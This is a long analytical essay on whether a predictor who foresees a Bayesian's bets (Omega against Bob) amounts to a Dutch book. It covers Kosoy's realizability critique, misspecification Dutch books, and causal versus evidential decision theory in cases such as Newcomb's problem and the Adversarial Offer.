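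bet yes: 1.1*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2.1*p* − 1

bet no: 1.1(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1.1 − 2.1*p*

These add up to 0.1 whatever *p* is, so the better side is always worth at least five cents. It is worth exactly five cents when *p* is 1/2 and more at any other credence. Refusing is worth nothing, so no value of *p* justifies it.

Suppose Bob becomes suspicious because the answer tends to be no when he bets yes, and his credence in yes falls to 0.3. He now expects to lose $0.37 on average by betting yes and to gain $0.47 by betting no, so he switches. Omega foresees this and starts asking questions to which the answer is yes.

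Planning ahead doesn't help either. Suppose Bob believes the table above describes exactly how Omega picks questions. Betting yes on both questions would cost him $0.475 a round on average. But according to the table, the answer to the question Omega asks is no in three cases out of four, so betting no on both would earn him 3/4 × $1.10 − 1/4 × $1.00 = $0.575. For any fixed distribution over answers and questions, the expected values of a plan and its exact opposite add up to $0.10, so one of them looks worth following. But the table describes how Omega responds to a Bob who bets yes. Once he changes his plan, Omega's choices change too, and he loses $0.475 a round again.

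To justify refusing, Bob would have to expect a loss whichever side he took. His chance of losing if he bets yes is his credence in no, and his chance of losing if he bets no is his credence in yes. If these credences don't depend on how he bets, they add up to 1, so they can't both be high. Both chances of losing could be high only if he believed that the answer would tend to be the opposite of his bet. Gelb presents this as a dilemma in which Bob can either believe in an odd causal structure, where his bet affects the answer, or go on losing.

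### What the scheme assumes

The argument needs six premises:

1. Bob has a single probability function, and so a single credence in yes when he bets.
2. That credence does not change with the side he bets on. This is act-independence.
3. Bob can choose his side after hearing the question, and a right answer wins him more than a wrong one loses.
4. Omega knows the answers.
5. Omega foresees how Bob will bet on each question.
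6. Bob has no source of randomness that is hidden from Omega.

From the first three it follows that Bob bets, whatever he believes about Omega. The other three ensure that he does badly.

The argument depends on Bob being free to choose either side. If Omega offered him only the yes side, he would decline whenever his credence in yes was below 0.476, and suspicion alone could bring it below that. The prize for a right answer must also be large enough. At $1.10, at least one side has positive expected value for Bob whatever his credence. At $0.90, the expected values of the two sides would sum to minus ten cents, and he would refuse both whenever his credence in yes was between about 0.474 and 0.526.

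Omega can choose questions that Bob will get wrong only because it both knows the answers and can predict his bets. If Bob chose his bets by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict, he would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and would earn five cents a round on average. Bayesian principles allow him to toss the coin when both sides of a bet look equally good to him, but they don't require it.

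None of these premises involves computing power. Bob could be a perfect reasoner with unlimited time, betting on the contents of sealed envelopes, and he would still lose if Omega had looked inside them and could foresee his bets. This does not yet explain why Bob doesn't learn from his losses after a thousand rounds.

### Why doesn't experience help?

Kosoy's explanation begins with realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the Bayesian's hypotheses. Under this assumption, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true ones. There is no general guarantee without it.

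Gelb illustrates this with a bettor who watches a series of coin flips and assumes that the coin has some fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After *h* heads in *N* flips, this bettor's credence in heads on the next flip is (*h* + 1)/(*N* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips simply alternate, the credence converges to 1/2. Gelb calls that a reasonable approximation, and as a forecast of how often heads comes up, it is. But suppose the bettor also has to bet on each flip, on the terms of the two-question bet, and picks heads when the sides are tied:

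| Flip | Credence in heads | Bet | Expected gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | $0.05 | Tails |
| 2 | 1/3 | Tails | $0.40 | Heads |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | $0.05 | Tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | Tails | $0.26 | Heads |
| 5 | 1/2 | Heads | $0.05 | Tails |
| 6 | 3/7 | Tails | $0.20 | Heads |

The bettor expected to make about a dollar over these six flips but lost six dollars. The pattern continues forever because each tail makes heads look slightly too rare and the next head restores the tie.

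Another of Gelb's sequences has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The forecasts are much worse here. At the end of each run, the bettor has a credence of about 2/3 in the side that won't appear at all in the next run, and the credence never settles. Yet someone betting on these forecasts would make money, because they favor the wrong side for only about the first third of each long run. So a bettor doesn't have to lose money just because the true world isn't among its hypotheses. The alternating coin ruins the bettor because every flip happens to go against it, whereas Omega chooses its questions to make the bettor lose.

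A bettor who also considered the hypothesis "the flips alternate" would soon notice the pattern and start to win. Omega could then change the pattern, since it only has to compute the bettor's next bet and arrange the opposite outcome. A bettor with more hypotheses is more complicated, and predicting its bets takes a still more complicated predictor.

Kosoy argues that the bettor can never model Omega perfectly. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) points out that a forecaster always needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses, because it has to work with them all. Realizability therefore requires a world simpler than the agent observing it. A world that contains Omega is not simpler, because Omega can work out everything the agent is going to do. A perfect model of Omega would have to include a perfect model of the agent itself. Talking to Daniel Filan on the podcast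 AXRP in March 2021, Kosoy compared this to the paradoxes of self-reference in logic, since if someone tells you what you are about to do, you can do the opposite.

In the same interview, she described Bayesians as having a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". All their hypotheses are simple enough to compute, so they are certain that the world is too. Omega takes advantage of this false certainty, which no evidence can change because conditioning never raises a credence of zero.

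Alignment researchers care about this because they want to prove that an AI system will behave well, and existing proofs usually assume realizability. That assumption fails when the system is part of the world it models, can modify itself, or deals with other agents that predict it.

### Does a Bayesian have to model everything?

Kosoy's remedy is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, in an infinite sequence of bits, every second bit might repeat the one before it while the others follow no computable pattern. A credal set can represent the repetition without constraining the other bits, by containing every probability function under which the repetition holds. A single probability function must also assign probabilities to the other bits, and if the agent can compute that function, those probabilities may be badly wrong. Kosoy's 2017 paper proves that, for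 any countable list of such partial hypotheses, some forecasting method converges to every true one, even if an adversary chooses the unconstrained part of the sequence after seeing the forecasts.

This doesn't show that every Bayesian fails at this task. The standard test case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that mixes hypotheses corresponding to all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) recounts how Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence that follows the repetition rule and on which this predictor fails. They chose the free bits using the predictor's own forecasts, and it never became reliably confident of the repeated bits. They also showed that a normalised version, whose probabilities add up to 1, learns every computable rule of this kind.

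Kusum proves a stronger result for a predictor with access to a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it may answer at random where any definite answer would produce a contradiction. With the oracle, the predictor's hypotheses can use its own forecasts. One such hypothesis follows the repetition rule on the repeated bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on all the others, so its score can differ from the predictor's only on the repeated bits. Because the predictor already gives this hypothesis some weight, the hypothesis can outscore it only by a limited total amount, which depends on the length of the program needed to state the rule. The predictor's errors on the repeated bits must therefore shrink toward zero, however wrong its other forecasts are. Kusum extends the result to rules that only set upper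 and lower limits on a probability.

This weakens the claim that a single probability function cannot cope with a world it cannot fully model. Kosoy called reflective oracles fragile on AXRP, because several agents can use them to model one another only if they have agreed beforehand on the oracle and the prior.

Learning partial rules would not stop Bob from losing. Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if its forecasts keep falling in some range, such as 60 to 70 per cent, the event happens with a frequency in that range. Suppose Omega always brings about the outcome that the predictor considers less likely. The event would then never happen after a forecast of 60 to 70 per cent, which calibration rules out if such forecasts keep recurring. So the forecasts have to move towards one half. At one half, each side of the $1.10 bet still looks worth five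 cents, so a bettor who relies on these forecasts keeps betting, and keeps losing unless the oracle's random answers hide the bettor's choice of side from Omega.

A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also questioned the diagnosis, arguing that an agent may be able to learn about a process without simulating it. Suppose a hidden rule assigns every network of points and lines either the size of its largest group of points that are all joined to one another, or the size of its largest group with no two joined. No known efficient method computes either number for large networks. Yet a learner who can choose which network to ask about can identify the rule with one question. If it submits ten points, all joined to one another, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 1. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole collection of hypotheses,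 rather than on how hard any one of them is to compute.

Kosoy replied that this was true but mostly immaterial. She argued that, outside contrived examples, a collection of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn rarely contains any that it can't feasibly evaluate. We build learning agents because we don't know much of what we want them to know, so their hypotheses have to be broad and mostly uninformative. She found it extremely implausible that such a collection, if we could specify it in practice and an agent could feasibly learn it, would also contain an exact description of the real universe.

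The reply is persuasive about the universe as a whole. But in the betting problem, a learner that has identified the example's rule still can't work out the number for a large network, so an Omega that can do so could still exploit the learner.

But Bob doesn't need a description of the universe to stop losing. "Whenever I bet with Omega, I lose a dollar" is a short hypothesis, easy to compute and well supported by his experience. He can't hold it because it violates act-independence, not because the world is too complex. It implies that he would have lost on either side, which means the right answer depends on the side he takes.

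## Is the predictor's scheme really a Dutch book?

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes Omega's scheme as a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair in advance but bring a "guaranteed" net loss. Bob's credences obey the probability axioms, so by the converse theorem, no fixed, finite set of bets that he considers fair or favourable can lose him money in every state. Omega's scheme doesn't contradict the theorem, because Omega changes its offer according to the answers.

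### An offer that depends on the answers

The two-question bet has four possible states, one for each combination of answers. The table compares Omega's scheme with three fixed offers, assuming again that Bob bets yes on any question:

| Answers to A and B | Bet on A only | Bet on B only | Both bets | Omega asks | Result of Omega's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | +$1.10 | +$1.10 | +$2.20 | Either | +$1.10 |
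| Yes, no | +$1.10 | −$1.00 | +$0.10 | B | −$1.00 |
| No, yes | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | +$0.10 | A | −$1.00 |
| No, no | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 | Either | −$1.00 |
| Average | +$0.05 | +$0.05 | +$0.10 | | −$0.475 |

None of the fixed offers makes Bob lose money in all four states. A bookie who offered bets on both questions every time would lose ten cents a round on average, and would come out ahead only when both answers were no. Changing the stakes wouldn't help the bookie, because any fixed bets Bob accepts on these answers have an average payoff to him of zero or more over the four equally likely states, so he can't lose in every one.

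Omega gives Bob the worse of the two single bets in each state. A bookie could write this as one contract that pays Bob $1.10 if both answers are yes and costs him $1 otherwise. Bob would value it at −$0.475 and turn it down. He ends up with the same payoffs from Omega because he hears only one question and considers yes and no equally likely.

The theorem still holds if the state also includes which question Omega asks. There are then eight states, and betting yes wins in four of them. In one of these four, A is yes, B is no, and Omega asks A. Omega never lets this happen, but Bob considers it possible. A coherent agent that expects to gain from a bet always gives some credence to winning it, even if someone who knows more can see that it will lose.

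### Three kinds of loss

Besides a sure loss, an agent can have an expected loss, meaning its average result is negative under the process that actually produces the questions and answers, whatever the agent expects. It can also have a long-run loss, meaning its chance of being ahead shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

The two-question bet produces an expected loss of $0.475 a round and, over many rounds, a long-run loss. It doesn't produce a sure loss, because Bob still wins a quarter of single rounds. To be ahead overall he has to win more than about 48 per cent of them. If each round uses fresh, independent questions, his chances are:

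| Rounds played | Chance that Bob is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 7.8% |
| 20 | 1.4% |
| 100 | Less than one in a million |

The chance never reaches zero, because Bob could be lucky every time. "Guaranteed" is too strong for any finite number of rounds, although the difference hardly matters in practice after a hundred rounds.

Kosoy's Alice ends up worse off because she picks the wrong side of every bet. But this follows from the stipulation that Omega always has a bet she will get wrong. If Omega has finitely many questions, Alice would answer them all correctly in some possible state. Her loss is certain once we assume that Omega succeeds, but her own credences don't rule out winning.

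The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the converse theorem is false on one reading of "sure loss". If a proposition is known to be true, a bookie can be sure of inflicting a loss on anyone whose credence in it is below 1. One remedy is to count only losses that don't depend on contingent facts (facts that could have been otherwise). Alice's losses depend on such facts, so this remedy excludes them.

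### Why the bookie may not know more than the agent

Philosophers usually build this restriction, the equal-information condition, into the story about the bookie. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes a cunning bettor who knows the agent's odds but has "no information about the world the agent lacks".

Mahtani gives an example of what would happen without it. Betty knows that somebody has just tossed a fair coin, but she hasn't seen the result. She would pay £0.50 for a ticket that returns £1 if the coin landed heads. A bookie who has seen the coin could choose to offer her the ticket only if it landed tails, and would then be certain to win. Yet there is nothing wrong with Betty's credence of one half. If her loss counted as a Dutch book, any agent who was uncertain about something a bookie might know would be incoherent.

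The reason for the condition is that an agent's coherence depends only on its credences. Mahtani imagines a bookie who sees a spreadsheet of the agent's credences and has no other information. If the agent is incoherent, the bookie can work out from the spreadsheet which bets to offer, as with the rain bettor. She quotes the philosopher Peter Milne, who makes the similar point that a set of bets is not a Dutch book if the bookie has secured a profit only on the actual outcome.

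The bookie's knowledge of the agent's future also has to be limited. In another of Mahtani's examples, someone starts the morning with a credence of 1/2 that the cricket will be cancelled, and sensibly raises it to 3/4 when storm clouds appear. A bookie who foresaw this could buy a ticket that pays £1 on cancellation from the person for £0.50 and sell it back at lunchtime for £0.75. The person would lose £0.25 whatever happened to the match, but only because the bookie knew about the change in advance.

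Omega plainly breaches the condition by knowing the answers. Its ability to foresee Bob's bets is a less obvious breach. The traditional Dutch book argument for conditioning already requires a bookie who knows how the agent would respond to each piece of evidence. A bookie who knows that Bob's credence in yes is 0.6 can work out that he will bet yes. At exactly 0.5, the bookie must also know how Bob breaks ties, which isn't in the spreadsheet.

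Omega's scheme fails Mahtani's own stricter test too, because the logical form of the two questions doesn't show which one Bob will get wrong.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, Susan Vineberg distinguishes a loss that follows from the agent's own beliefs and values from one that depends on the bookie knowing more facts than the agent. The first kind reveals a defect internal to the agent. The rain bettor could have found the problem by adding two numbers, whereas Bob could check all his credences and find no inconsistency. By this standard, Omega's scheme is not a Dutch book, and Bob's losses are not evidence that his credences are irrational, though they might still be evidence against his way of deciding.

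### Sealing the answer in an envelope

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) anticipate the equal-information objection to a similar scheme, in which a seller puts money only in the boxes she predicts the buyer won't take. The scheme targets agents that judge an act by what it would cause and ignore what it would indicate. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose letting a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside. The seller then knows no more about the contents than the buyer does.

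The same arrangement works for the two-question bet. Omega chooses a question, writes it on an envelope and seals the answer inside. A bookie who hasn't seen the answer reads the question to Bob and offers the usual terms. Bob's bets turn out as before, and the bookie still makes $0.475 a round on average.

One might reply that Omega's knowledge is still at work in the choice of question, and that the bookie is merely its agent. This is a fair complaint if Bob doesn't know where the envelopes come from. But we can tell him exactly how Omega prepares them, and he will go on betting. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that Omega foresaw a yes and that it foresaw a no:

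- If Omega foresaw a yes, the answer is yes with probability 1/4.
- If Omega foresaw a no, the answer is yes with probability 3/4.

Before he bets, Bob's credence in yes is therefore 1/2, and he values a bet on either side at five cents. Once he has bet yes, he can infer that Omega foresaw it. His credence in yes drops to 1/4, and he now values his bet at −$0.475, as the bookie does. Act-independence applies when Bob compares the two sides before betting, but it doesn't stop him from learning from his own bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer note the same change in their buyer, who agrees with the seller about the deal as soon as he has paid.

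The envelope restores equal information, but Bob still wins if both answers are yes, so he does not face a sure loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider sure losses arguably more convincing than expected losses, because the decision theories they compare calculate expectations differently. They get a sure loss by adding an earlier step in which the buyer can pay a small fee to cancel the next day's offer.

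This also works against Bob. Suppose Omega has already sealed the envelope, and Bob knows on Monday that he will face the bet on Tuesday. He foresees that he will bet and that he will have a one in four chance of winning whichever side he takes. He expects to lose $0.475, so he would pay $0.40 on Monday to cancel the bet. That leaves him $0.40 poorer in every state, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers. Like Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, this assumes that he can't commit on Monday to refusing the bet on Tuesday.

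This is much closer to a classical Dutch book. The bookie has no private information, and the loss comes partly from Bob's own reasoning. On Monday he treats his future bet as evidence about the answer, but on Tuesday he ignores that evidence when choosing. The converse theorem doesn't apply to him because it assumes that an agent values all its bets with the same credences. However, the loss depends on act-independence, which Bob could in principle give up while keeping a single probability function, so the example is not yet a reason to adopt a credal set.

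### Dutch books against a mistaken model

Bob may also lose because he misunderstands how Omega chooses its questions. In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani study when such errors expose a Bayesian to a Dutch book.

Their agent wants to know the true state, such as where someone has hidden a prize, and makes discoveries that bear on it. Each state determines the probability of each discovery, but the states have no objective probabilities. After every discovery, the agent assigns probabilities to the states and a bookmaker offers it a bet. The bookmaker can choose the bet based on the discovery but not on the true state. The agent declines bets with an expected value of zero.

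Catonini and Lanzani define two kinds of book. In a deterministic Dutch book, the agent's total is never positive, whatever the state and whatever it discovers along the way, and the total is negative in at least one case. This is slightly weaker than a sure loss, because the agent may sometimes break even. The other kind is a Dutch book in expectation. For every state *s*, it satisfies

Σ *p*(*h* | *s*) × *g*(*s* | *h*) ≤ 0

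with a strictly negative sum for at least one state. The sum runs over the possible discoveries *h*. Here *p*(*h* | *s*) is the true probability of the discovery in that state, and *g*(*s* | *h*) is what the agent gains or loses there on the bet offered after *h*. Catonini and Lanzani give two reasons to care about such books. A large population whose members make different discoveries would suffer the loss in total, and a single agent that faced the same problem again and again could be ruined in the long run.

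An agent is safe from deterministic books exactly when its present credences are always a weighted average of the credences it may have next. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.5 today and will be 0.6 or 0.8 tomorrow, depending on the forecast. A bookmaker can buy a $1 rain ticket from it today for $0.52 and sell the ticket back tomorrow for $0.58, for a guaranteed profit of six cents. In the cricket example, the person's credence might have fallen instead, so a bookmaker without foresight could not count on selling the ticket back at a higher price.

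Catonini and Lanzani prove that the weighted-average condition is the same as updating by Bayes' rule with some set of likelihoods, which are the probabilities the agent gives each discovery in each state. The likelihoods need not be correct, so a Bayesian agent with a badly mistaken model is safe from deterministic books unless it still considers a state possible after a discovery has ruled it out. In that case, the bookmaker can promise an enormous prize in that state and collect money in all the others.

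Avoiding Dutch books in expectation requires much more. The agent's beliefs after every possible discovery must be ones it could have reached from a single prior with the correct likelihoods. The prior may be a ranked list of probability functions, in which case the agent moves down the list if a discovery is incompatible with everything it took seriously at first. This is surprising because, without objective probabilities for the states, no prior is wrong, and it is hard to see what would make an updated belief wrong.

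A variant of the Monty Hall problem shows how such a book works. A car is behind one of three doors, A, B or C. The host secretly draws a door at random, then goes backwards from it around the circle A–B–C and opens the first door without the car. The agent knows only which door the host opened. The true probabilities are:

| Car behind | Host opens A | Host opens B | Host opens C |
|---|---|---|---|
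| A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Suppose the agent always gives each of the two closed doors an even chance of hiding the car. If the host opens A, the bookmaker offers a bet that pays the agent 3 if the car is behind C and costs it 2 if the car is behind B. After the host opens B, the bet pays 3 on A and costs 2 on C, and after the host opens C, it pays 3 on B and costs 2 on A. The agent expects to gain 0.5 each time, so it accepts. But wherever the car is, the agent has one chance in three of winning 3 and two chances in three of losing 2, so it loses 1/3 on average.

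The bookmaker knows how the host chooses a door but not where the car is. An agent that started with equal credences and used the correct likelihoods would give B a credence of 2/3 after the host opened A, and would refuse the bet. Someone who applied the familiar puzzle's solution would do worse than the agent who splits the odds evenly, because they would favour the door that the host probably didn't draw, which in this version is more often the wrong one.

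We can apply these results to Bob by treating the two answers as the state and Omega's question as the discovery. Bob gives the four combinations of answers equal credence and thinks he learns nothing from Omega's choice of question. We assume for now that Omega keeps choosing questions as it would for someone who always bets yes.

Omega's own bets are not a Dutch book in either of Catonini and Lanzani's senses, because Bob gains $1.10 if both answers are yes. The figure of −$0.475 is an average over the four states, whereas a book in expectation must not give him a positive average in any single state. But a bookmaker who knows Omega's method can offer Bob other bets that guarantee a loss. When Omega asks A, the bookmaker offers a bet that pays Bob $4 if A is yes and B is no, and loses him $1 otherwise. When Omega asks B, the bet pays $4 if A is no and B is yes, and again loses him $1 otherwise.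 Bob gives the winning combination a credence of 1/4, so he expects to gain $0.25 and accepts. Omega never asks A when A is yes and B is no, and never asks B when A is no and B is yes, so Bob loses $1 in every state.

This is a deterministic Dutch book, and it falls under the exception because Bob still considers a combination possible after the question has ruled it out. Suppose instead that when the answers differ, Omega asks the wrong question one time in ten. The question then rules nothing out, so Bob will sometimes collect his $4. He is safe from deterministic books, but the same bets still form a book in expectation. If the answers differ, he loses an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $4 = $0.50, and if they are the same, he loses $1. In both versions the bookmaker understands Omega's method and Bob doesn't, so his losses come from a factual error, not from inconsistent credences.

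Correct likelihoods would protect Bob from these Dutch books. On hearing question A, he would lower his credence in yes to 1/4, refuse the $4 contract and bet no. But the likelihoods he has just learned stop being correct once he switches to no, because Omega's choice depends on how Bob is going to bet as well as on the state. In Catonini and Lanzani's framework, the probability of each discovery depends only on the state.

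## Can a Bayesian turn the bets down or toss a coin?

Commenters on Kosoy's post thought a Bayesian could avoid losing forever. One pointed out that Bayesians can recognise when somebody else knows more, and can treat the offer of a bet as evidence that the other side expects to profit. The same commenter added that choosing at random is a familiar defence against an opponent who predicts your moves, and had read nothing suggesting that Bayesians can't use it. Another replied that "rationality" would be a better word for what the first commenter meant, since Bayesianism is a more specific view about how to represent and update beliefs. Whether Bob can escape depends on which of his assumptions we count as part of being Bayesian, and act-independence matters most.

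### What suspicion can and can't do

Suppose a stranger offers Bob only the yes side of the $1.10 bet. Bob thinks the stranger is equally likely to be an expert, who makes this offer only when the answer is no, or someone with no idea, who makes it either way. Before the offer, Bob gave yes an even chance. Conditioning on the offer lowers this to 1/3, so the bet is worth 2.1 × 1/3 − 1 = −$0.30. Bob declines, as the reader said a Bayesian could.

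If the stranger lets Bob choose his side, the same suspicion only moves him to the other side of the bet.

Nothing changes if Bob becomes certain that Omega foresees his bet and picks the question to beat him. Let *f* be his credence that Omega foresaw a bet on yes. As with the sealed envelope, the answer is yes with probability 1/4 if Omega foresaw a bet on yes and 3/4 if it foresaw a bet on no, so Bob's credence that the answer is yes is 3/4 − *f*/2.

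| Credence that Omega foresaw yes | Credence that the answer is yes | Value of betting yes | Value of betting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −$0.475 | +$0.575 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | −$0.21 | +$0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | +$0.31 | −$0.21 |
| 0 | 0.75 | +$0.575 | −$0.475 |

At least one side of the bet looks profitable in every row, but Bob's estimates shift as he decides. If he leans towards "yes", he should suspect that Omega predicted this, which makes "no" look better, and leaning towards "no" makes "yes" look better again. He can settle only where the two sides look equally good, and there he still expects to gain five cents from either one.

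### Treating the bet as evidence

To refuse, Bob has to let his credence in the answer depend on his own bet. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether agents should reason like this. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the two main positions formally. Let *A* be the agent's act and *U* the resulting utility. An evidential reasoner picks the act *a* with the highest value of

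*E*(*U* | *A* = *a*)

which is the utility it expects given that it does *a*. A causal reasoner picks the act with the highest value of

*E*(*U*(*a*))

where *U*(*a*) is the utility that would result if something outside the agent set its act to *a* and left alone everything the act doesn't influence. Sjölander finds no consensus on which of them is right.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects you to also take an open box containing $1,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates that if the predictions are right nine times in ten, the evidential value of taking only the closed box is $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both. A causal reasoner takes both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000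 either way.

Bob has been a causal reasoner so far. If he reasoned evidentially, he would notice that his chance of winning is 1/4 given either bet, yes or no. He would then value each bet at −$0.475, as Omega's side does, and refuse both. He would also refuse whenever he put his chance of winning each bet below 1/2.1, or about 0.476.

This Bob is still a Bayesian, because he has one probability function, updates it by conditioning and maximises expected value. He also has a justification for turning the bets down, so Kosoy's claim that no such justification exists needs act-independence as an extra premise. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* states that premise, but Kosoy's post leaves it unstated.

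Gelb thinks that dropping the premise means postulating an odd causal structure, but the only odd part of the structure is Omega's skill. Bob's habits of mind influence both his bet and, through Omega's forecast, the question he hears. His bet is therefore evidence about the answer, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't change the answer to A or B. Bob doesn't have to believe that saying yes changes what is written in a sealed envelope, which would be odd.

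It is harder to say whether Bob should act on such evidence. Sjölander's running example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Even if smoking itself does no harm, it is a sign of the lesion, so by a simple evidential calculation someone who enjoys smoking might have to give it up just to avoid evidence that they have the lesion. Most people find this silly. Defenders of evidential reasoning have replies, but because of this objection many philosophers would rather Bob lose than reason this way.

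The evidential escape also fails if Bob can work out Omega's forecast before he bets. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant in Newcomb's problem only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce that the closed box is empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence. Similarly, if Bob is an engineer and knows that Omega expects every engineer to say yes, the answer is no with probability 3/4 however he bets. Even an evidential Bob would then bet no, and he would lose if Omega had foreseen this.

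In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz mentions philosophers who think deliberating agents should always regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, evidential Bob has to accept act-independence, and he goes back to betting.

### The Adversarial Offer

A causal reasoner ends up with less money than an evidential one in Newcomb's problem, but this isn't obviously a fault, because a predictor could enrich the followers of any decision rule by rewarding them for following it. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a case in which a causal reasoner loses money despite being free to walk away, and called it the Adversarial Offer.

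A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer to leave:

| Seller's prediction | Money in box 1 | Money in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer takes box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

Buyer and seller both believe that the seller's predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and the buyer has no random device that the seller can't predict. A box costs $1, and whichever one the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly. Buying therefore loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average, so an evidential reasoner buys nothing.

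A causal reasoner treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has an expected profit of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the causal reasoner buys it. Bob has the same problem because his credences in the two answers must add up to 1, so they can't both be low.

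The cancellation fee that cost Bob $0.40 is modeled on the opt-out version. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so they pay and are certain to lose $0.20. The loss comes from how the buyer will reason on Tuesday, so an evidential reasoner who knew that they would turn causal overnight would also pay on Monday.

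Causal reasoners can sometimes defend changing their minds. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines them, they would pay to commit themselves to taking one box, but afterwards they want both because they can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made her prediction by Monday. The philosopher Arif Ahmed makes a related argument, which *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* sets out. The usual case for taking both boxes rests on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it leaves you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which paying the $0.20 would violate.

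### How causal theorists reply

Causal theorists present Newcomb's problem, which has the same kind of predictor, as a case that their theory gets right. This weakens the reply, open to some of them, that their theory was never meant for such cases.

Ratificationists instead modify the theory to require that an agent choose an act that still looks best once the agent knows it will choose it. No option in the Adversarial Offer or the two-question bet is ratifiable in this sense. If Bob knows that he will bet yes, he would rather bet no, and if he knows that he will bet no, he would rather bet yes. If he knows that he will refuse, he learns nothing from Omega's choice of question, and betting looks worth five cents. His only ratifiable option is to toss a coin that Omega can't predict, if he has one.

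Another repair is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday whatever plan they would have committed to on Monday. This removes the reason to pay the $0.20, but it doesn't change the plain Adversarial Offer, which has a single decision, so the buyer still loses $0.25 there on average. The repair works if the buyer instead follows a plan they would have chosen before the prediction, but then an unrelated earlier decision can change what they should do. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is examined by the predictor on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Because the peppermint gives them a decision before the examination, they now have to take one box, a result few causal theorists will want.

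*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025), a reply to a similar case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, argues that a causal reasoner takes the risky option only if it is neutral about risk, so a cautious one can play safe. This would work for Bob when the prize is $1.10, because he expects to gain only five cents. But Omega can raise the prize. With two questions, Bob wins one time in four, so Omega profits on average at any prize below $3. At $2.90, Bob thinks he has an even chance of winning $2.90 or losing $1. With ten questions to choose from, Omega could offer more than $1,000 for a right answer and still profit on average. Someone cautious enough to refuse an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $1 would refuse nearly every bet.

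Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, counters with a sequence of choices in which an evidential reasoner predictably does worse than a causal one. He argues that such comparisons prove little, because for almost any two theories there are cases that favour each. That is a good reason not to treat Bob's losses as proof of evidential decision theory, but it doesn't show how a causal Bob could refuse to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a causal reasoner who holds several probability distributions and judges each purchase by the least favourable one. This reasoner buys neither box and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but is no longer a Bayesian.

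### A sure loss from two side bets

*Dutch-Booking CDT*, by the decision theory researcher Abram Demski, makes a related argument in which the bookie doesn't have to predict anything. It uses an old problem called Death in Damascus, in which Death has foreseen where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. You can stay or run. A causal reasoner chooses each option half the time and, while deciding, believes it has an even chance of surviving.

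The bookie offers a side bet as part of the same decision. It costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent gives survival a probability of 0.5, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5. After the agent acts, but before anything else happens, the bookie offers it 0.5 units for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now treats its act as evidence that it has no chance of surviving, so it agrees. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent loses 0.5 units on the bets in every state. It takes the first bet even if it foresees the second, because the bookie will offer the second either way.

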